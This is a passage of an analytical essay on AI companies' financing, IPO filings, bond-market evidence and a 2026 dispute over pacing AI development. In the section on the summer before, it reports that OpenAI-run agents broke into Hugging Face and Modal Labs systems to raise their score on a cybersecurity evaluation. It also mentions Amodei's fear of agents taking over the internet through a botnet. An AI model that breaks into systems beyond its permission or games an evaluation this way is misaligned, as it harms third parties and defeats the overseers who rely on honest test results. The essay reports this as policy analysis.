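Aschenbrenner has risked money on his forecast, which few forecasters do, but he now also profits when other people come to believe it. The fund's gains are better evidence that companies were spending heavily than that the spending will lead to a decisive strategic advantage, since suppliers get paid even if their customers lose the race or there turns out to be no race. Outsiders can see only part of the portfolio because quarterly filings omit private stakes and short positions.

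### OpenAI and the backstop

By November 2025 OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, and expected to end the year with annualised revenue of about $20 billion. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps the government for help with financing. She spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", which would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more against each data centre.

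A guarantee of this kind can be worth a lot to the borrower even if the government never pays out. If the guarantee cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 5%, the borrower would save $4 billion a year because taxpayers would have taken over the lenders' risk.

Friar withdrew the remark that night. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that her use of the word had "muddied the point". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, answered the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. He acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American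 chip factories.

OpenAI had made related requests in writing nine days before Friar spoke. In a letter to the White House science office, Chris Lehane warned of an "electron gap" with China, which was building power stations much faster than the United States. He asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of goods such as transformers.

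Altman's denial was therefore accurate about guarantees, since those in the letter were for OpenAI's suppliers, but incomplete about public money. The tax credit would have helped pay for data centres directly and could have been worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion project.

### Too strategic to fail

A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much damage that lenders expect the government to rescue it. They then charge it less interest, so it can take risks it could not otherwise afford. An AI company might similarly become too strategic to fail if officials thought its collapse would let China win the race. Intel is a partial precedent. The Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the struggling chipmaker in August 2025, partly because it wanted advanced chips made in the United States.

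Sacks's reply is strong if a single company gets into trouble. A government that wants an American winner does not need that winner to be OpenAI, and a bankrupt company's data centres and engineers would mostly stay in the country under new owners or employers. His reply is much weaker if all five companies get into trouble together, which is more likely when they have all borrowed on the same expectation about demand. The government would then have to choose between rescuing the industry and losing it, after telling voters that the country could not do without it.

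A government that considers a company indispensable may rescue it, but may also nationalise it, which is a risk for shareholders. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's plan to go public.

### What companies wrote for investors

An executive can exaggerate in a speech at little legal risk, but a company has to be more careful in its registration statement, the document it files before first selling shares to the public in the United States. Buyers can sue the company over an important false statement in it, even if nobody meant to deceive them. But the law gives a company more room for opinions it honestly holds, and detailed warnings help protect it. Its lawyers therefore want cautious claims and a long list of risks, so the list is weak evidence of what its managers fear.

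SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, went public that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that companies able to fit their models and computing power together most efficiently are "best positioned to win the AI race". In this passage the race is commercial. SpaceX argued that cheaper computing lets a company train better models, which attract more users, and that "AI leadership" depends on building capacity quickly. SpaceX mentioned China in the summary to support its plan for data centres in orbit, saying that China's electricity generation was growing about twice as fast as America's.

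SpaceX estimated its potential market in AI at $26.5 trillion, excluding China and Russia, which is about 85% of annual US GDP. Most of this, $22.7 trillion, would come from business software. The company cautioned investors not to rely too heavily on such estimates. In 2025, its AI business had revenue of $3.2 billion, an operating loss of $6.4 billion and capital expenditure of $12.7 billion. In the first three months of 2026, the AI business invested $7.7 billion, more than nine times its revenue for that quarter.

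Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) concluded that SpaceX's offering depended more on expected growth and investors' deference to Musk than on the existing business. The company hoped for a valuation of $1.75 trillion, about 94 times its 2025 revenue.

SpaceX has also agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, nearly five times what SpaceX's AI business earned in 2025. After the first three months, either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. SpaceX told investors it had enough capacity left for its own models. But a company convinced that computing power would soon determine a single winner would be unwise to rent so much of it to a rival.

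Musk had spoken more freely outside the prospectus, saying in October 2025 that xAI's next model, Grok 5, had a 10% chance of reaching AGI and that the chance was rising. In the prospectus, SpaceX described Grok 5 as a model in training, in a passage about spare computing capacity.

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in the equivalent section of Meta's filing.

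Mills points to Anthropic's account of the risks of buying too little computing power and of buying too much. The company had underestimated its needs in the past, and if it now overestimated them, it would be paying for expensive equipment it could not fully use. Some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their use quickly. Missing certain payments could put the company in default on other agreements. Anthropic's account is more balanced than Pichai's, perhaps because Anthropic has no search or advertising business to absorb a surplus.

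The race between companies is prominent in Anthropic's S-1 filing. The company acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If that interpretation is right, Anthropic has told investors that its profits depend on completing, in time, the process most likely to produce a lasting lead.

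In Anthropic's filing, China appears mainly as a source of business problems. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the company's warnings that competitors in less regulated regions could move faster, the US or Chinese government might close markets, rivals might copy its models, spies might steal them, and a crisis over Taiwan could disrupt chip supplies for years. Dario Amodei's essays instead present China as a rival for military supremacy. The two accounts don't conflict, since investors need to know about lost sales and blocked chips, but readers would learn less from the filing than from the essays about why Amodei wants his company in the race.

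Readers also disagreed about how frankly Anthropic described the danger of its product. It told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Mills calls unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks the company played the danger down by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating most problems with AI's behaviour as routine. Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who believed that estimate would care about it far more than about any clause on chip supplies.

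Anthropic's structure gives it some freedom to hold back from the AI race. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balancing shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of AI. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder decisions, so outside investors could not easily force the company to race, though they could sell their shares.

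OpenAI has published no such document. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it is expected to go public in 2027.

### What bond prices reveal

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect AI to transform the economy, because a share can rise on hopes for one company's profits. Economists have therefore studied interest rates on government bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the reasoning in an essay that grew into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should push up long-term interest rates. In a simplified form,

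*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *δ* − *u*.

Here *r* is the yearly interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *δ* is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings useless. *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and *u* is the effect of the extra saving people do when the future is uncertain.

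Suppose *ρ* is 0.5%, *γ* is 2, expected growth is 1%, and the other terms are zero. The interest rate is then 2.5%, close to what 30-year inflation-protected American bonds paid in 2025. If people came to expect growth of 10% a year, the rate would rise to 20.5%. If they instead expected a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would rise to 7.5%.

Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. AI's progress since then has made the second explanation much more plausible. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a theoretical objection, arguing that growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods, such as treatments for ageing, people may want to save to afford them, which would hold interest rates down.

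*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines changes in interest rates rather than their level. The version revised in July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. It measures how the yields on American government bonds, the returns they offer buyers, moved from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and repeats the exercise with 15 days on each side. Because releases often came close together, it uses a regression to separate their overlapping effects.

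Long-term yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi assigned fake release dates at random within each year 5,000 times. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that the probability of a movement as extreme as the real one was about 4% in the shorter window and 13% in the longer one. A stricter method, which shifted the bond data in time, gave 8% and 15%. The result is suggestive, but 30 releases are too few to establish it.

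They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for AGI earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the first group.

This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts if faster AI means faster growth. Taken literally, the formula implies that the average release led investors to cut their forecast of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because *γ* is 2. Over 30 releases, the cut in expected growth would add up to about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Ten-year yields were somewhat higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022, so other news must have more than offset any downward effect of AI.

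Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, so people who buy safe bonds expect less for themselves even as the economy grows. The rich also save more, and their savings may go into bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean lower growth expectations. In work that Andrews and Farboodi cite, Kung and colleagues propose that good news about AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer.

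The same research has led readers to opposite conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", because the first version of the research, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, pointed to lower expected growth or less fear of disaster. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because bonds with no direct connection to AI moved at all. They also mention a 2026 study by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from technology companies' capital spending that the industry expects high growth, with great uncertainty.

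None of this shows that investors expect a single winner. The closest evidence comes from *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which compares models that companies keep private with models anyone can download. Yields fell around private releases and rose around open ones. Investors may expect ordinary people to gain more when AI spreads freely, but the simple formula would give the same result if they thought open models were more dangerous.

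High valuations for several AI companies at once don't show whether investors expect one winner or several. If five companies each have a 20% chance of earning $1 trillion while the others earn nothing, each is worth $200 billion before its costs. Each is worth the same if they are certain to split the $1 trillion equally. A better test would be whether a strong model from one company lowers the value of its rivals, but that is hard to measure while most of them are private or belong to larger firms.

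### Deep hype and the revenue of 2026

Belsunces Gonçalves suggests why investors could commit so much money on such uncertain beliefs. Ordinary technology hype is short-lived, because a product soon arrives or disappoints. In what he calls deep hype, promoters promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nothing that happens now can prove them wrong. They leave open what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and what it will be worth. Uncertainty about which country will lead adds urgency.

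He gives venture capitalists a central role. They fund companies without profits and technologies that don't exist yet, and some also claim to be protecting humanity's future, which can make an extreme gamble look like a duty. SpaceX's prospectus fits this description well. The company proposed to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" and claimed the largest market in human history for an AI business that was losing about twice its revenue.

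Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months and more than OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025. The adjusted operating margin was 11%, and the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Customers were paying for work the models could already do, rather than for a promise about AGI. A company that refused to buy chips in 2024 because it thought AGI was hype would have missed that business. Investors who believed the promises were also right that the models would keep improving quickly, which many sceptics had doubted.

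Anthropic's spending commitments have since grown along with its revenue. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put its future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Mills and Mowshowitz give higher figures for its computing commitments, $750 billion and roughly $800 billion, probably because they count more kinds of contract. At the third-quarter pace, $800 billion is about 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic would have serious trouble meeting its commitments if growth stopped. If revenue doubled every year, it would take in that much in a little over three years, though it would also have other expenses.

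Revenue by late 2026 therefore justified much of the spending up to then, but not yet what companies had promised to spend in later years. One company's success also doesn't justify its competitors' spending. If the winner takes most of the profits, Anthropic's growth hurts anyone who lent money to its competitors.

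## The autumn 2026 dispute over slowing down

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies said that AI development should slow down, but they did not give up the idea of a race with China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who started the discussion, wanted American companies to go slower without losing their lead. President Trump replied that the lead was what mattered. Over the next three months Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, six companies promised outside audits, and Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks.

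### The summer before

The companies began to talk about slowing down after a security breach. That summer, AI agents run by OpenAI broke, without being told to, into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, who in 2017 had asked the government for billions of dollars to keep up with China, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", so that society had time to protect itself against what the new models could do.

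Some of his staff went further and signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, Leo Gao, compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" that companies would have to coordinate to slow. Gao was using the nuclear analogy to argue for slowing down, whereas politicians had used the atomic bomb as a reason to hurry.

Anthropic had temporarily changed its own pace by the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company that slows down on its own can speed up again at any time, and its competitors can't tell whether it has slowed down.

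### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published his plan on Saturday 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that two things had changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face breach had alarmed him, even though it did little damage. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

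Amodei still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Researchers would have learned little about those dangers from studying them. Advocates of racing had long argued that safety research needs capable models. Amodei accepted this, and concluded that now that researchers had such models in 2026, they needed time to study them.

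His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that it kept its promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
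- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify that those governments complied.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He promised that progress would "still seem fast".

### What the lead can pay for

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei also argued that companies in democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could otherwise overtake them. He cited Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to support the view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Amodei thought that China would take risks with alignment that American companies were avoiding, and that even if nothing went wrong, it could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example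 with AI-driven drones.

In terms of the earlier payoff example, Amodei puts a very low value on a Chinese victory but sees a high risk of losing control if both sides race. He therefore wants both countries to hold back, and fears the United States doing so alone.

The lead therefore limits how long American companies can slow down on their own. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its companies delay reaching a dangerous level of capability by six months. If China keeps its old pace, both countries will reach that level at the same time. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, but the best Chinese models were only months behind in 2026, so American companies could not have gained that much time alone within his limit.

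One way to close the gap is for China to slow down too, which is the purpose of Amodei's last step. Another is for the United States to lengthen its lead by denying China chips, and Amodei wanted to keep the export controls. Anthropic had argued in an earlier paper on US–Chinese competition that democracies had a substantial lead in computing power and mainly needed to avoid wasting it.

Knowledge leakage could also help, although people usually cite it as a reason not to rely on a lead. If Chinese companies learn from American models, they will have less to learn from when American progress slows. If each month of American delay also delayed China by half a month, a six-month lead would allow a twelve-month delay. Nobody has measured the actual effect, and it would be smaller if Chinese companies made up for the lost help with their own research.

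Opponents of a slowdown need to show that China would keep going, that it could pass the United States in the time available, and that being passed would do lasting harm. Amodei accepted most of this, so anyone who convinced officials that the American lead was only a few weeks could use his own rule to argue that there was no time to slow down. His proposal therefore needed an agreed way to measure the lead, which would not be easy because the leading models often change rank and differ in many ways.

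### The companies and the president

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The laboratories' agreement was a real change, because each company had treated its competitors' speed as a reason for its own. But endorsing a joint slowdown commits a company to nothing until the others join.

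Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A general slowdown could help it stay ahead, but Altman and Musk could also gain if Anthropic slowed more than their companies did. We can't judge from these motives whether the danger is real. Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, and mainly objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators, which would meet part of that objection.

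Trump responded two days after the chief executives had spoken, telling reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He repeated the point online, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said that the United States had to keep its lead over China (CNA, 2026, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount*). He said the only guardrail AI needed was "a strong and smart president" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

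Some commentators thought Trump's instincts were right, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. But a conspiracy to help China is hard to reconcile with Amodei's opposition to selling advanced chips there. Trump himself had approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China nine months earlier. If the lead depends on computing power, selling those chips reduced it without adding any time for safety work.

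Trump's opposition mattered most for Amodei's plan for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, because they needed the government's help to do so legally. Congress was unlikely to provide it over his objections. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI, and several bills were still pending in December. European governments offered little help either. They said halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026), although Amodei had not proposed halting it.

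It is less clear that the race was Trump's real reason. He had disliked AI regulation long before September, and he and his allies dismissed the warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. He might have turned the companies down even if China had had no AI industry. But the prospect of losing to China gave him a reply the companies found hard to answer, since their own leading spokesman on the subject agreed that losing would be a disaster.

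### A view from Beijing

Hsiao reports that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American strategy of containment. The government that controls those outlets wants access to American chips, so their reading is no more neutral than Trump's. But it has some basis in what Amodei wrote. He hoped to slow down without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he wanted to keep restricting China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation. Beijing could see his disagreement with Trump as one about how fast America should develop AI while keeping China behind.

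Amodei was first asking American companies to admit inspectors and delay their own products, and only later asking anything of China. A plan meant purely for containment would not begin with demands on American companies.

Chinese suspicion of Anthropic predated the dispute. An earlier analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described the company's work on safety, defence and public policy as a narrative that strengthened its market position.

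The containment charge points to a practical problem with any agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual one. A threat might persuade Chinese leaders that they would do worse without a deal. It might also confirm what their newspapers were telling them and push them to make China less vulnerable to threats, as the chip controls had done.

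### What the lead is for

Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what leading in AI would mean, since one country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more of its factories, cars and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters to national security only if it changes what one side can do to the other, which a higher place on a leaderboard would not do. One lead that would matter is the ability to attack computer networks without the defender being able to detect the attack or repair the damage.

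His criticism works well against Amodei's own example, since drones depend on factories as well as software. If Chinese drones were dangerous, a modest Chinese lead in models would not necessarily be the reason.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey China. This objection is less convincing, because Amodei feared both that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems and that they might keep control and use them for conquest. Amodei's argument is weaker when he contrasts those projects with American companies that are "carefully preventing" such accidents. The accident that led him to write the essay happened at an American company, and he acknowledged milder ones at his own.

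A large American lead may itself be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before it was too late. If so, China would have the strongest reason to attack during the same period that the lead gives the United States for safety research. Amodei would have to answer that a slower, inspected American programme frightens Chinese leaders less than a fast one, which seems plausible only if they believe the inspectors.

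### The summit and the accord

Xi Jinping visited Washington less than two weeks after Trump denounced the slowdown. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had urged the two governments to use their September talks to discuss pacing explicitly, along with their shared worry about losing control of AI models. Bessent, whose warning about a Chinese lead Amodei had quoted, led the American side and so was in charge of discussing the risks with China.

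The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about the technology's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent had focused on the channel in the meetings before the summit. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The White House did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

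Even a vague arrangement between Washington and Beijing could be useful. If runaway agents from an American laboratory attacked Chinese power companies, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But a hotline would not limit how fast either country develops AI. The agreement to call AI in general "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, also makes it harder to tell whether the two governments are discussing chatbots or systems that could overpower them both.

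On 29 September, Trump hosted the industry's leaders and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), none of which limits how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

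The accord did produce some deadlines. In early December the White House announced that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, and they set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Amodei thought the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. How similar they are depends on how much access the auditors get. An auditor who reviews documents a few times a year would learn much less than one who works alongside the staff and can watch a model being trained.

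Trump was willing to accept the parts of the safety agenda that did not reduce America's lead. He could set up a hotline and ask for audits while still promising to win. But he had just said that nothing mattered more than winning, and a limit on the speed of AI development would have contradicted that.

### Six weeks

Anthropic then acted alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It also called for a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and for rules on the pace of the most advanced models. Amodei still considered stopping AI development neither possible nor desirable, and repeated that authoritarian states must not be allowed to "build AI first". He praised the September hotline with China and the encouragement of further cooperation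 as progress.

He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of learning from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, until January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay, and smaller experiments would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

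This is the clearest case of a company choosing to go slower than it could. Anthropic had competitors close behind, new investors to satisfy and enormous bills for computing power. At the pace METR measured that autumn, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks, so Anthropic could have lost business by delaying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. He complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

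Fear of an accident had persuaded company leaders to accept some restraint, which years of criticism of the race narrative had not done. They accepted it while still believing in the race with China. A six-week delay is well short of a lead of several months, so Amodei never had to choose between safety and staying ahead. He would face that choice if a Chinese model caught up while Anthropic still thought its own next model was unsafe to train.

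The delay also doesn't stop other companies from training their models, and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continue. Gaining the year or two that Amodei wanted would require the other leading companies to slow down too, and they would need help from a government that had told them to press ahead.
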